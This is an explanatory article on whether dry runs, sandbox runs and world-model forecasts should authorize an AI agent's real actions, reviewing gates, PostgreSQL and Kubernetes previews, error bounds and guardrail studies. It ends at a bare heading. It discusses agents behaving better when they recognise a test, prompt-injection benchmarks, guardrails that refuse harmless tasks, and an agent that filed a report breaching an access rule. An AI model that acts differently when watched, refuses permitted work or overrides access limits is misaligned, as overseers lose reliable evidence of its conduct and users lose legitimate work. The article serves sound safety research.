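# Whether simulated or previewed AI plans should carry authority over real actions

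## Plans, previews and two meanings of authority

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to carry out tasks such as editing files, sending email, changing cloud settings or moving money. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so developers often have an agent show what it is about to do, rehearse the action on a copy, or ask a model to predict the consequences before it acts. There is no settled view of how much such a preview should affect the decision to act. It might only inform whoever makes the decision, or a bad preview might be enough to stop an action. A bolder idea is that a good preview should be enough to let the action go ahead.

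Suppose an engineer asks an agent to clear unused files from a shared project folder. The agent returns a list of twelve proposed deletions: old build outputs, some duplicate images, a directory of logs, and a folder of invoices from 2019. The engineer reads the list and thinks it looks right. The engineer might then delete the files based on the list, or the agent might delete them itself because nobody objected. It isn't obvious that the list justifies either action.

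The list is a plan, a proposed sequence of actions that nobody has yet carried out. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) propose an architecture for agent software and include a warning in their definition of a plan: "A plan is not authorization to execute". In their scheme, a plan becomes executable only after separate decisions about policy, authority, trust and confidence. Execution is the real run, in which the files disappear from the real folder. The software records execution separately from the plan, which makes sense because the two can differ.

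A preview is any output produced before execution that shows or predicts what a plan would do. The bare list of files is a limited preview because it leaves out what happens once they are gone. The engineer could ask for a better one. In a dry run, the real deletion tool processes the request and reports what it would remove, but makes no lasting change. In a sandbox run, the agent deletes the twelve files in an isolated copy of the folder, then checks whether the project still works. A world model, learned or hand-written, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Here it might be a language model that predicts which programs will break without the files.

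A gate, unlike any of these, is a point that an action must pass before it can take effect, and where a person or a program can refuse it. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) formalizes this as a function that takes the requested tool call, the agent's identity and limits, and a set of policy rules, and returns allow, deny or escalate. The call cannot run unless the function returns allow. The inputs don't include a forecast of consequences, so a gate can work without a preview.

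The `git clean` command in Git, a version-control system, comes close to the invented case. It removes files that Git does not track. With the option `-n`, it does a dry run, which only lists what it would remove. To delete anything under the default settings, the user must either add `-f`, for force, or use an interactive mode, which shows the list and lets the user filter it, pick items by number or confirm each deletion. The tool contains a preview, a gate and the execution, but its designers kept them separate, so a user can force the deletion without a dry run, and doing a dry run does not authorize the deletion.

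### A reason to believe and a permission to act

"Authority" has two meanings here that philosophers keep separate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a theoretical authority's judgement, such as a doctor's diagnosis, is a reason to believe something, while a practical authority's directives are reasons to act. A preview's evidential authority is theoretical. It is the weight the preview deserves as a reason to believe that an action will have certain effects. This weight comes in degrees, and better testing can increase it.

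Permission is a decision, by someone or something entitled to make it, that a particular action may go ahead. It belongs to practical authority but is weaker than a command, because it allows the files to be deleted without giving anyone a reason to delete them. The encyclopedia entry calls this mechanism normative power, the ability to change people's rights and duties by following some procedure. For example, an owner who consents to someone else's use of a thing gives that person a new permission.

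Either kind of authority can exist without the other. Suppose the agent deletes the folder of invoices in a sandbox and correctly reports that this frees 40 gigabytes and that every program in the project still works. If company rules require the firm to keep its invoices for ten years, deleting the real folder is still forbidden, even though the report is accurate.

The engineer owns the directory of logs and tells the agent to delete it. An old script somewhere in the company may read those logs at the end of each quarter, but its author has left and nobody can find the script. No preview can show for certain what the deletion will do. The agent still has permission, because the engineer was entitled to make the decision, even though it may well be imprudent.

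A natural reply is that the preview could include the rules. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, study forecasts of this sort. Their world model computes

$$\hat r = W(x, a, \mathcal{P}; h),$$

where $x$ is the agent's current context, $a$ the candidate action, $\mathcal{P}$ the safety policies and $h$ how many steps ahead to look. The result $\hat r$ contains a risk flag, the policies that the model expects the agent to violate, and a short rationale. Such a model might well have caught the invoices. But its output is still a prediction, now partly about rules instead of files. If it wrongly reports no violation, the deletion was forbidden all along.

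Joseph Raz, the philosopher whose account of practical authority is the standard reference point, asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". On Raz's view, an authoritative directive pre-empts other reasons, so the subject acts on it instead of weighing it alongside them. If the company's records officer forbids deleting the invoices, the engineer is not supposed to weigh that against the 40 gigabytes. Evidence, by contrast, is usually weighed, so a second sandbox run that turns up a broken program can outweigh the first. The contrast is imperfect, because Raz also thought that expert advice could pre-empt a layperson's own reading of the evidence.

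The two do differ in normative power. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, uses Raz's definition, on which an act exercises such a power only if it is of a type that people would generally perform to bring about the normative change in question. Signing a contract is such an act, even if the signer didn't realise what the document was, but holding a belief is not. McMyler imagines copying a neighbour's gardening techniques because she evidently knows what she is doing. That may be sensible, but it isn't obedience, since she hasn't told anyone to do anything. McMyler is writing about people, but the point seems to apply to software too. A prediction that twelve files are unused, however reliable, is the wrong kind of thing to be a permission.

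Raz's own theory also suggests the best objection. Under his normal justification thesis, one normally shows that someone has authority by showing that people act better on the reasons that already apply to them when they follow that person's directives than when they rely on their own judgement. A preview would then seem to have practical authority too if engineers who defer to it lose fewer important files than engineers who read the lists themselves. McMyler, writing about beliefs, answers that the thesis tests whether an attempt to exercise authority succeeds, and so presupposes that somebody has made one. On that view, the thesis does not apply to a preview, because a forecast is not an attempt to exercise authority.

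A person can make permission for an action depend on a preview. For example, a folder's owner might decide in advance that an agent may delete any file that a sandbox run shows to be unused. A preview that shows this then allows the deletion, but the permission comes from the owner, who made the preview a condition of it. This is probably the only coherent way to let previews permit anything, and it moves the argument to whether the owner was entitled to make the rule and wise to make it.

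Security engineers use "authority" in another sense. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) defines execution authority as the power to cause a protected change, whether or not that power is legitimate. An agent with an administrator's password has execution authority over the invoices even if nobody has given it permission to change them. Permission can also exist without execution authority, as when the engineer approves a deletion that fails because the disk is read-only. Some recent designs, such as the one proposed in *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), use software to keep proposal, authorization and execution separate.

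In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of language-model systems for running online services, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) warn that people may mistake success in a sandbox for evidence that a system can run production by itself. Of the 22 systems they audited, 14 only advised a human operator, six could investigate but change nothing, and two could make changes within limits. Neither of those two had a controlled comparison of outcomes in production.

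### Advisory, blocking and permitting use

Let $p$ stand for "someone entitled to allow this action has allowed it" and $g$ for "the preview came out well". In advisory use, the action goes ahead if $p$ holds, and the preview can only influence whoever decides. In blocking use, the action needs both $p$ and $g$. In permitting use, $g$ alone is enough under a standing rule like the folder owner's, and nobody looks at the particular case.

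Zhao, Liu and colleagues illustrate advisory and blocking uses of a world model with an agent about to publish a statistical report whose draft still contains private identifiers. In the advisory version, the agent may consult the world model, receive a warning to redact, and publish anyway. In the blocking version, the software intercepts the draft, returns it with feedback, and assesses the redacted replacement from scratch. The environment's own permissions and tool restrictions still apply in both versions, so a good forecast never allows the agent to do something it lacks permission to do.

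A preview meant only to block actions can in effect permit them when no other check would stop them. If the agent's account can already delete anything in the folder, for example, the environment's own checks will not prevent a deletion, and the forecast is the last check before the files are deleted.

People who want previews to stay advisory can cite the invoices. A preview covers only what its maker thought to include, while the person deciding may know about a retention rule, or about a colleague on leave who still needs one of the images. Sharma and Shah's procedure for human approval fits this view. The approver receives the predicted side effects together with the objective, the plan, the risk and the alternatives, and can allow, deny or modify the plan, or ask for more evidence.

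One reason to let a preview block actions is that an agent or a hurried engineer can ignore advice. A veto is also a modest power to give an imperfect tool, because it can only stop actions that would otherwise have gone ahead. A mediocre preview with a veto therefore cannot directly cause a deletion that nobody allowed, though it can do indirect damage if people stop checking because they trust it.

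One argument for letting previews authorise actions is the volume of actions to approve. Fatmi observes that agents produce proposals faster than people can review them, so manual approval cannot intervene in every one. If a person has to approve each temporary file, either the work stalls or the person stops reading. Where a preview predicts effects better than a tired reviewer does, requiring the reviewer's approval may make things worse. The guaranteed safe AI research programme takes this idea furthest, as it aims to release actions based on a proof about a world model.

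In blockchain software, a simulation is more than advice but does not itself authorise a transaction. Confirmed transactions are usually irreversible, and *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes preview and simulation as the last layer of defence before confirmation. Systems for high-value transactions increasingly treat accurate simulation as a baseline requirement, so that the user approves exactly what the software will sign and submit. The simulation is a precondition for approval, which a human or a policy still has to give.

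### The costs of the two errors

A preview can wrongly flag a harmless deletion or miss a harmful one. If the preview can only block actions, a false alarm causes delay, and whoever grants permission can still catch a harmful deletion that the preview missed, but if the preview itself grants permission, nobody else is left to catch it and the loss may be irrecoverable.

A little arithmetic shows how demanding this makes permitting use. Let $q$ be the probability that a deletion is harmful even though its preview came out well, $D$ the cost of holding up a harmless deletion, and $L$ the loss from a harmful one. Releasing the deletion has the lower expected cost only when $qL < (1-q)D$, which is the same as

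$$q < \frac{D}{D+L}.$$

If a delay wastes an hour and a lost file destroys a thousand hours of work, $q$ has to be below about one in a thousand. A preview that is wrong about one file in two hundred exceeds that limit by a factor of five. Over twelve files, if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one deletion does harm is about 6%. If a recycle bin makes it possible to restore a file in an hour, $L$ equals $D$ and the threshold rises to one half. How much a preview may permit therefore depends on how good the backups are as well as how accurate the forecast is.

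Delay can also have drawbacks. In experiments by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, blocking on predictions multiplied the average number of tokens (units of text a model processes) by about 6.3 on office-type tasks. With one of the four models, GPT-5.6-Terra, the task-completion score fell from 89.8 to 85.2 out of 100.

Refusing an action can itself cause damage. Under computer security's long-standing principle of fail-safe defaults, a system grants access only on explicit permission, so it refuses when something goes wrong. Massacci, a security researcher at the University of Trento, points out that this assumes "denied access" is a safe state. That assumption is reasonable for the invoices but poor for an incident like the one Zhao, Qian and colleagues describe, in which a faulty release of a payment service slows down every checkout until someone rolls it back. A gate that delays the rollback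 until a preview finishes prolongs the slowdown. Sharma and Shah leave room for such cases. When an approver does not answer in time, their architecture follows a "safe default" that the organisation's policy has to define.

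## How previews are made and where they differ from execution

Previews range from running almost all of the real software to running none of it. Dry runs and sandbox runs use the real tool, while learned world models and language models that imitate the tool's replies do not. In general, the less real software a preview runs, the more of its output is guesswork, but even a good dry run leaves out things an engineer would want to know.

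### Dry runs and rolled-back transactions

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster of machines, has a fairly thorough dry run. To change something, an engineer or an agent sends a request to a central server, and adding the parameter `dryRun=All` makes it a preview. The server checks that the sender may make the change, fills in default values, merges the change with any existing object and validates the result. It also runs the admission controllers, which are plug-ins that can modify or refuse a request. It skips only the final step of storing the object, and returns either the object it would have stored or an error.

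According to *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for Kubernetes' dry-run feature, the developers had to check every built-in admission controller and change those with side effects so that dry runs would not trigger them. The controller that enforces quotas, for example, updates the available quota when a request comes in. Other admission controllers are separate services written by outside programmers. The server rejects a dry run that would call one of these services unless its programmers have declared the service safe for dry runs, so the guarantee of no side effects depends on those declarations being accurate.

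The larger omission is what happens after Kubernetes stores an object. Background programs detect the new object and start the software it describes. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, a guide to an add-on for running web services, explains that none of this happens in a dry run. The server also doesn't contact external systems, even to look up the software image named in the request. A request with a misspelled image name could therefore pass the dry run and fail in the real run.

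Databases allow a fuller rehearsal. A transaction is a group of changes that the database either commits (keeps) or rolls back (discards). For statements that modify data, PostgreSQL's documentation recommends starting a transaction, running the statement under `EXPLAIN ANALYZE`, and rolling back. The database executes the statement, so the run times and row counts are measured, not estimated. An engineer who expects to delete forty old invoices may learn this way that the statement would delete four thousand.

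A rollback does not undo everything, though. As PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions* explains, the counters that generate successive identifiers never reclaim a number, so a rehearsal that creates an invoice can leave a gap in the invoice numbers. If the rehearsed statement resets a counter, other users see the new value at once and the rollback does not restore the old one.

The rehearsal can also miss errors. PostgreSQL's *SET CONSTRAINTS* describes consistency rules that the database checks only when a transaction commits, so it never checks them in a rehearsal that is rolled back. Deleting invoices that payments still refer to could therefore pass the rehearsal and fail in the real run. The engineer can avoid this by setting the database to check such rules after each statement.

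### Sandbox runs

A sandbox run can reveal more than a dry run because it carries the action out in full. In the shared-folder example, it would reveal a program that needs one of the deleted images, which Git's list of files could not do.

A sandbox includes only what its developers have copied or simulated. They can usually copy a folder or a database, but not a bank, a mail provider or a script on someone else's machine that reads the logs every quarter. They replace such services with stand-ins, which are often crude. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use personal applications, compares code-based stand-ins with the real tools. The researchers reconstructed the exact state before each recorded real call and loaded it into the stand-in, so any difference had to come from the tool's logic. Stand-ins based only on documentation returned generic error messages where the real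 server had specific codes and formats. Those that also drew on the real tools' observed behaviour scored roughly three times as high on two measures of text similarity. An agent that handles errors well in a sandbox may therefore encounter quite different ones in production.

A copy also goes out of date. Most sandboxes do not update when the original changes, so a copy made on Monday does not contain a file that a colleague added on Tuesday. By contrast, engineers keep a digital twin, which is a digital representation of a particular machine or industrial process, synchronised with the real one.

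### Language models that imitate tools

Writing a stand-in for every tool takes time, so some developers have a language model make up the replies. UiPath's *Configuring simulations for agent tools* describes a commercial version. The developer supplies sample inputs and outputs, and the model generates a similar output for each call without contacting the real service.

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate system. Fixed rules first check that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right names and types. A helper model then checks for errors of meaning, such as "Apple Inc." where the tool expects the stock ticker AAPL. If the call passes, a model writes a reply in the tool's format and updates a short summary of the state, such as the number of apples in a shopping cart. At the end, a judge model compares the results with a checklist based on the task.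 The rules caught every formatting error, but the helper models caught only 63–71% of the errors of meaning.

Zhang and colleagues tested the judge on solutions that a standard evaluator had already marked as successes or failures. It accepted 96.7% of the successes when given replies from real tools and 91.3% when given imitated replies. It also accepted one in eight of the failures with either kind of reply, so better imitation would probably not have lowered that rate. Gecko uses a successful simulated plan only as guidance for an agent that then works with the real tools, so its previews are advisory.

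Gecko's models have to infer a tool's behaviour from its description. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on an easier problem, giving them the complete current state and the tool's source code and asking them to predict the reply and the new state for 400 calls. They got the state right 99–100% of the time when a call changed nothing, but 10–23% of the time when it changed something, or 19–25% with step-by-step reasoning switched on. In a larger set with 100 calls at each level of complexity, they got 53–81% right when one value changed and 1–6% when five did.

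The scoring is strict. One call updated five values, including a timestamp from the system clock, and a model that identified all five still failed because its timestamp was 34 seconds off, an error few people would care about. Values that exist only at run time, like this timestamp, appear in just 23–28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes. Even if none of those failures counted, the six models with a published breakdown would still get about 58–70% of such calls wrong. Newer models have since overtaken all seven and may well do better.

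These errors are also hard to notice. On calls with five changes, GLM-5 produced the correct reply 90% of the time but the correct state only 2% of the time, so someone who read only the reply would usually have seen nothing wrong. On calls with three or more changes, models often left out newly created records, such as a log entry for returned equipment, even though showing such side effects is a large part of a preview's purpose.

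Imitation can also cause false alarms. Four models rejected a call to add three valid wildlife observations, for reasons that aren't in the code. Three of them reported that valid latitudes were invalid, and the fourth reported duplicates within a minute of each other, though the observations were more than eleven days apart.

Long lists of identical changes were easier to predict. Models often predicted the result correctly when a call blocked ten consecutive dates in a calendar, because they only had to repeat one pattern. Deleting twelve files from a folder may be closer to this case, at least for the list of files.

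### A "preview" that takes real actions

Salesforce's *agent preview start* documents a command that opens a test conversation with an agent built on the company's business software. For an agent still in development, the user must choose one of two modes. With `--simulate-actions`, an AI model imitates the actions without calling the real ones. With `--use-live-actions`, the agent executes real code and automated workflows in the organisation's Salesforce account, so a workflow that emails customers will email them during the preview.

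For an agent that is already published, the two options have no effect, and the command always uses live actions, even if the user asks for simulation. By the definitions used so far, live mode is execution, or a sandbox run if the account is an isolated copy, regardless of the command's name.

The term "dry run" is also ambiguous. In Kubernetes' command-line tool, `--dry-run=client` only prints the object the tool would send, while `--dry-run=server` has the server process it. An approval rule that requires "a successful dry run" should specify which kind.

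### Learned world models

Developers train a world model on records of what followed past actions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, describe its operation in two steps. The model first condenses the history $h_t$ of observations and actions into an internal state,

$$z_t = e_\theta(h_t),$$

and then gives probabilities for the next internal state if the agent takes a candidate action $a_t$:

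$$p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

A world model may also predict the next observation, a reward, a safety cost, and events such as the end of the run or a broken constraint. To preview a longer plan, the software feeds each predicted state back into the model as the next starting point.

The internal state can lack facts that matter for safety. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in something that determines which action is safe. In their example, a robot's internal state has lost the position of a hidden obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path. Similarly, a model trained to predict whether a software project still builds may not keep track of which files are invoices, because that prediction usually doesn't depend on it.

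The training records also limit previews, because they contain only what people or agents did. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) notes that such records alone cannot establish the effect of an action that nobody took. If nobody has ever deleted the directory of logs, a forecast of what deleting it would do is an extrapolation from other deletions.

### What previews usually leave out

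Previews differ from execution most obviously in how they handle outside services. Kubernetes' dry run doesn't contact them, a sandbox replaces them, and a language model generates made-up replies from them in a simulation. A preview can show that an agent would send a correct payment request, but not that the bank would accept it.

Differences in credentials are easier to overlook. A sandbox often uses a test account, which may have more or fewer permissions than the real one. If it has fewer, the agent may be able to open files in the live system, such as payroll records, that it couldn't open in the sandbox. Kubernetes avoids this mismatch by requiring the same authorization for a dry run as for the real request. The drawback is that any account that can preview a change can also make it.

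Some values don't exist until the action happens. The Kubernetes documentation advises users not to rely on the random names, unique identifiers, timestamps and network addresses in a dry run's response, since the real request will probably produce different ones. This matters most in plans with several steps, where a second step that uses an address from the preview of the first may fail or reach the wrong service.

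Previews also tend to treat the agent as the only one acting. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial society with tens of thousands of AI agents, in which a simulator checks each agent's planned actions against the platform's explicit rules. An action that was feasible when planned can still be infeasible later because other agents have moved prices or used up supplies.

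People's reactions are probably the hardest to predict. A preview of an email shows the text and the recipients, but not whether someone will forward it to a journalist. The board game Diplomacy is a simpler version of the problem, because all the players write their orders in advance and the moves take effect together. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* tested how well language models could predict the game five steps ahead, and most of them almost never got the exact position right. The errors grew faster when the models had to guess the other players' orders. An office is probably harder to predict than the game, because it has no fixed rules and most people in it never write down their moves.

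### How error grows with the length of a plan

A small error at one step of a preview can make every later step wrong. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives an extreme example from ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. An agent completed 97% of its tasks when a prompted language model simulated the game, but only 3% succeeded when the researchers replayed the same actions in the real game. The model would describe a change that the game doesn't allow, and its later descriptions would stay consistent with that change, so the agent could complete a task in the simulation with actions that failed in the real game.

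Under certain assumptions, it is possible to calculate how bad this can get. The usual measure of the gap between two probability distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is their total variation distance, which *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) defines as the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_A |\mu(A) - \nu(A)|.$$

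Suppose that the predicted distribution over next states is within distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one for every state and action that could come up, and that the same plan runs from the same starting point once in reality and once in the model. By a standard result, two distributions can be sampled jointly so that the draws differ with probability equal to the distance between them. If the next states in the two runs are sampled this way, runs that have agreed so far diverge at the next step with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The chance that they ever diverge over $H$ steps is therefore at most $H\varepsilon$.

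If the runs never part, then whatever happens in one also happens in the other. Let $A$ be any event during the run, such as the loss of an invoice, with true probability $P(A)$ and predicted probability $\hat P(A)$. The two can differ only because of cases where the runs part, so

$$|P(A) - \hat P(A)| \le H\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 20$, the prediction can be off by up to 20 percentage points. If the model predicts a 1% risk of harm, the true risk is only guaranteed to be at most 21%.

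*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) improves on this by tracking how much the two distributions still overlap. In the notation here, the overlap after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. For the example, this gives a maximum error of $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18.2 percentage points, so the true risk is at most about 19.2%. The result applies to the state at step $t$, so it covers harm along the way only if the state includes a record of what has happened.

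Suppose a plan has twenty calls, each with an independent 1% chance of corrupting a folder. A model that ignores this chance predicts no risk, but the true risk of corruption is 18.2%.

In the earlier example of a file worth a thousand hours of work, the risk of harm had to be below about one in a thousand. To guarantee that over twenty steps, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about one in 20,000, even if the predicted risk were zero.

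Showing that a model meets such a standard is hard because $\varepsilon$ has to hold for every state and action that could come up, and a benchmark score is only an average. Most software tools are close to deterministic, so a model that confidently predicts the wrong state is at distance 1 from the truth on that call, however well it does on others. A model that gets 99% of benchmark calls right may still get all of the unusual ones wrong, including any that are dangerous.

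But $H\varepsilon$ is an upper bound, and actual errors may grow much more slowly. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), one model's error grew exponentially with the length of the prediction, while three others were much steadier. On a task with a spinning object, the error even fell, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), however, tested eight world models and video generators over nine rounds of actions, and most were below 75% consistency after the fifth or sixth.

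Simulators improve with training and with fresh observations. In *From Word to World* (2025), a language model fine-tuned as a simulator reached 96% consistency in ALFWorld, so the 3% result doesn't apply to every simulator of that game. The trained models did worse in open-ended settings, but starting the simulation from real search results raised consistency there from 56% to nearly 100%.

This suggests previewing a few steps at a time and checking the real state in between. Checking stops one wrong prediction from distorting the next, but the preview of each step can still miss a harm, and that risk adds up over the plan. The agent also has to carry out the early steps before anyone has a good preview of the later ones, so this approach doesn't help if the first step is the irreversible one.

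### When the agent recognises a test

The bound also assumes that the agent follows the same plan, or the same rule for choosing actions, in the preview and in reality. An agent that decides what to do as it goes may behave differently in the two. If it recognises a sandbox and behaves better there, the preview is weak evidence about the live run, even if the sandbox copies the environment perfectly. An agent might well recognise a sandbox from generic error messages and implausible data. One remedy is to approve the exact actions from the sandbox run and replay only those, although the agent then can't adapt if something has changed.

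Some language models remark during a task that it looks like a test, which makes good results in simulation harder to interpret. If a new model takes fewer improper actions in simulated office work than its predecessor did, it may behave better in general or only when it suspects a test, and researchers can't tell which from the scores alone. A model may also recognise a test without acting differently because of it. To find out whether recognition changes its behaviour, researchers have to vary whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same.

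## Whether predicted consequences make agents act more safely

A forecast can be wrong fairly often and still be useful if an agent does less harm with it than without it. Programs called predictive guardrails use such forecasts to predict the consequences of each action an agent proposes, and block the action if those consequences look dangerous. Reactive guardrails judge an action only by how it looks when the agent proposes it.

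*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a harmful action that a reactive guardrail would probably miss. An agent is setting up a Python project and the code won't run, so it changes the operating system's own version of Python. This looks like a harmless upgrade and fixes the immediate problem, but other programs depend on the old version, and repairing the damage may mean reinstalling the system.

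### How SafePred works

SafePred is a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. When the agent proposes an action $a$, a separate language model acts as the world model. It receives the action, a description of the current screen, the task, the agent's plan, its most recent steps and a list of safety policies. In a single reply, it describes what will change on the screen, how the action will affect the rest of the task, and which policies the action would violate. A fixed rule turns the violations into a risk score $r(a)$, and the action goes ahead only if

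$$r(a) \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the developer sets in advance.

If the score is too high, the software holds the action back and sends the agent an explanation and guidance. The agent then proposes a different action, which the world model forecasts from scratch. This repeats until an action passes or the agent runs out of attempts. In one test, an agent was about to fix a vulnerability in a web application by overwriting some code, and the world model predicted that this would break the file. The agent followed the guidance and fixed the vulnerability by replacing two faulty lines with one safe database query.

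The world model gives a general judgement of the long-term effects instead of simulating the future one step at a time. In a long simulation, each wrong prediction feeds into the next and errors build up (the $H\varepsilon$ bound gives the worst case). But a general judgement leaves no intermediate steps for anyone to check.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. On 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark, the agent complied with the safety policies in 99% of tasks, up from 87% without a guardrail, and completed 35% of them, up from 22%. The WASP benchmark tests whether web agents obey instructions that an attacker has planted in a page, known as prompt injection. On WASP, compliance rose from 55% to 98% and completion from 63% to 98%. HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail, reached 93% compliance on both benchmarks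 but completed only 24% of the OS-Harm tasks and 76% of the WASP tasks.

There is much less evidence that looking far ahead helped. Of the 100 OS-Harm tasks, 44 involved long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text. The agent already complied in 41 of these without a guardrail, so SafePred could only improve the other three, and it did. The paper gives a completion rate of 35% on these tasks, but that is the rate for all 100, and no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives 35%. The paper's other figures imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred, one more than without a guardrail.

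SafePred was also only slightly better than reactive guardrails at judging individual actions. It correctly labelled 90.6% of recorded WASP steps as safe or unsafe, compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard. The bigger difference in completed tasks therefore probably came from the guidance SafePred returned with a refusal. Without the guidance about individual actions, the agent still complied in all 44 long-term tasks but completed only seven.

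The quality of the world model mattered too. With a small model trained for the purpose, compliance on OS-Harm was 94%, but completion was 23%, about the same as with no guardrail. Small models without this training often rated reasonable exploration as high risk. Even with the best world models, vague safety policies led to poor risk judgements. SafePred also nearly doubled the tokens used per task and roughly tripled the time.

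### SeerGuard and the price of refusing

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate phone apps. It first screens the user's instruction and refuses openly harmful ones, such as a request to forward all verification codes to another number. Then, before each tap or swipe, a world model takes the current screen, predicts a description of the next one, and labels the action safe or unsafe. If the label is unsafe, SeerGuard ends the task, whereas SafePred asks the agent for a safer action.

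The researchers tested it on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. Their risk-cost score combines two kinds of error:

$$\mathrm{RCS}_\alpha = \alpha \cdot HC + (1-\alpha)\cdot LR,$$

where $HC$ is the share of high-risk tasks that the agent completes, $LR$ is the share of low-risk tasks that it refuses, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the first error. Lower scores are better. At $\alpha = 0.8$, SeerGuard cut the score from 0.347 to 0.135 for an agent built on Qwen3-VL. A companion score, which rewards refusing high-risk tasks and completing low-risk ones, rose from 0.191 to 0.596 at the same weighting.

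A combined score can hide a large loss of usefulness. Yu and colleagues publish the scores at several weights, which lets readers solve for the rates behind them. For GPT-5.1 without a guardrail, for example, $0.8\,HC + 0.2\,LR = 0.301$ and $0.5\,HC + 0.5\,LR = 0.192$, so $HC$ is about 37% and $LR$ about 1%. The same method gives the rest of this table.

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed, without → with SeerGuard | Low-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused |
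|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 43% → 13% | 42% → 34% | 0% → 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% | 1% → 22% |
| Gemini-3.1 | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% | 0% → 26% |

SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the harmful completions, but it also reduced the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks from 92% to 65%. That drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the usability loss as minimal. The tradeoff may still be worthwhile for bank transfers, but it probably isn't for calendar entries.

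It is also unclear how much the forecasts contributed. SeerGuard's world model answered 76% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 83% for people. SeerGuard tested each stage on its own and swapped in another guard model, but it didn't test a version that judged each action without predicting its result. The benefit might come mostly from having another model check the action.

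### Giving the forecast no authority, a voice or a veto

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao and colleagues varied how much authority the forecast had. Agents worked with no forecast, with a world model they could choose to consult (advisory use), or with a gate that checked eligible actions and returned those with a bad forecast (blocking use). The study tested four language models as agents, and in the main experiments each also served as its own world model.

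The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office-style workflows with limits on which tools, files and information an agent may use. Its safety score, out of 100, falls when the agent crosses one of these limits, and its completion score gives partial credit for unfinished work.

| Acting model | Safety: none / advisory / blocking | Completion: none / advisory / blocking |
|---|---|---|
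| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 |

Blocking raised the safety scores of all four models by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Completion fell by about one point for Qwen, nearly five for GPT-5.6-Terra and more than eight for GLM, but did not fall for Gemini. Advisory forecasts had no consistent effect. They lowered the safety scores of Qwen and GLM, and raised GPT-5.6-Terra's by 2.6 points while lowering its completion by 6.5 points.

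The other benchmark, IS-Bench, consists of simulated household tasks such as cleaning an electric fan. Blocking clearly helped only one model on these tasks. The share of runs in which the agent finished the task safely, according to the benchmark's checks, rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini. It fell from 28% to 21% for GLM and changed by less than two points for the other two models.

Some of these differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model in the advisory household runs, yet its rate of confirmed safe completion was 5.5 points lower than in the runs without one. Forecasts can't have caused that drop, although the presence of an extra tool might have. In the office tasks, Qwen's score without forecasts ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across three sets of runs. The larger gains from blocking in those tasks are well above that 2-point spread, but Gemini's 2.7-point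 gain may be noise.

Blocking also raised average token use per office task from about 135,000 to 850,000, the 6.3-fold increase mentioned earlier. Household tasks used about three times as many tokens as they did without forecasts. Much of the increase comes from resending the history and policies to the world model for each check, and from the agent's revisions.

### Agents that do not ask, or ask for reassurance

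The four models consulted the world model in 25–47% of runs in the office tasks and 0–16% in the household tasks, so its predictions could not help in most runs. After a consultation in the office tasks, the agent changed its next action about nine times out of ten. But the recorded rate of correcting an unsafe action to a safe one was only 0–20%, so most of the changes did not make the agent safer.

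Zhao and colleagues cite a similar finding by Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. Some agents seldom called the world model, and agents sometimes misinterpreted its predictions. Requiring agents to use the simulation didn't consistently improve their performance, so low use is only part of the problem.

Records of individual runs suggest another reason, which is that agents may take a favourable forecast as confirmation whether or not it is correct. In one run, an agent checked a compliance report before filing it, because filing was irreversible. The world model found no personal data in the report and predicted no violation. The agent took this as confirmation and filed the report, but the benchmark recorded a breach of a rule about access to a neighbouring case. In another run, an agent used a zero-risk forecast in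 the same way before publishing something, and the benchmark found nothing wrong.

### Risks that the forecasts miss

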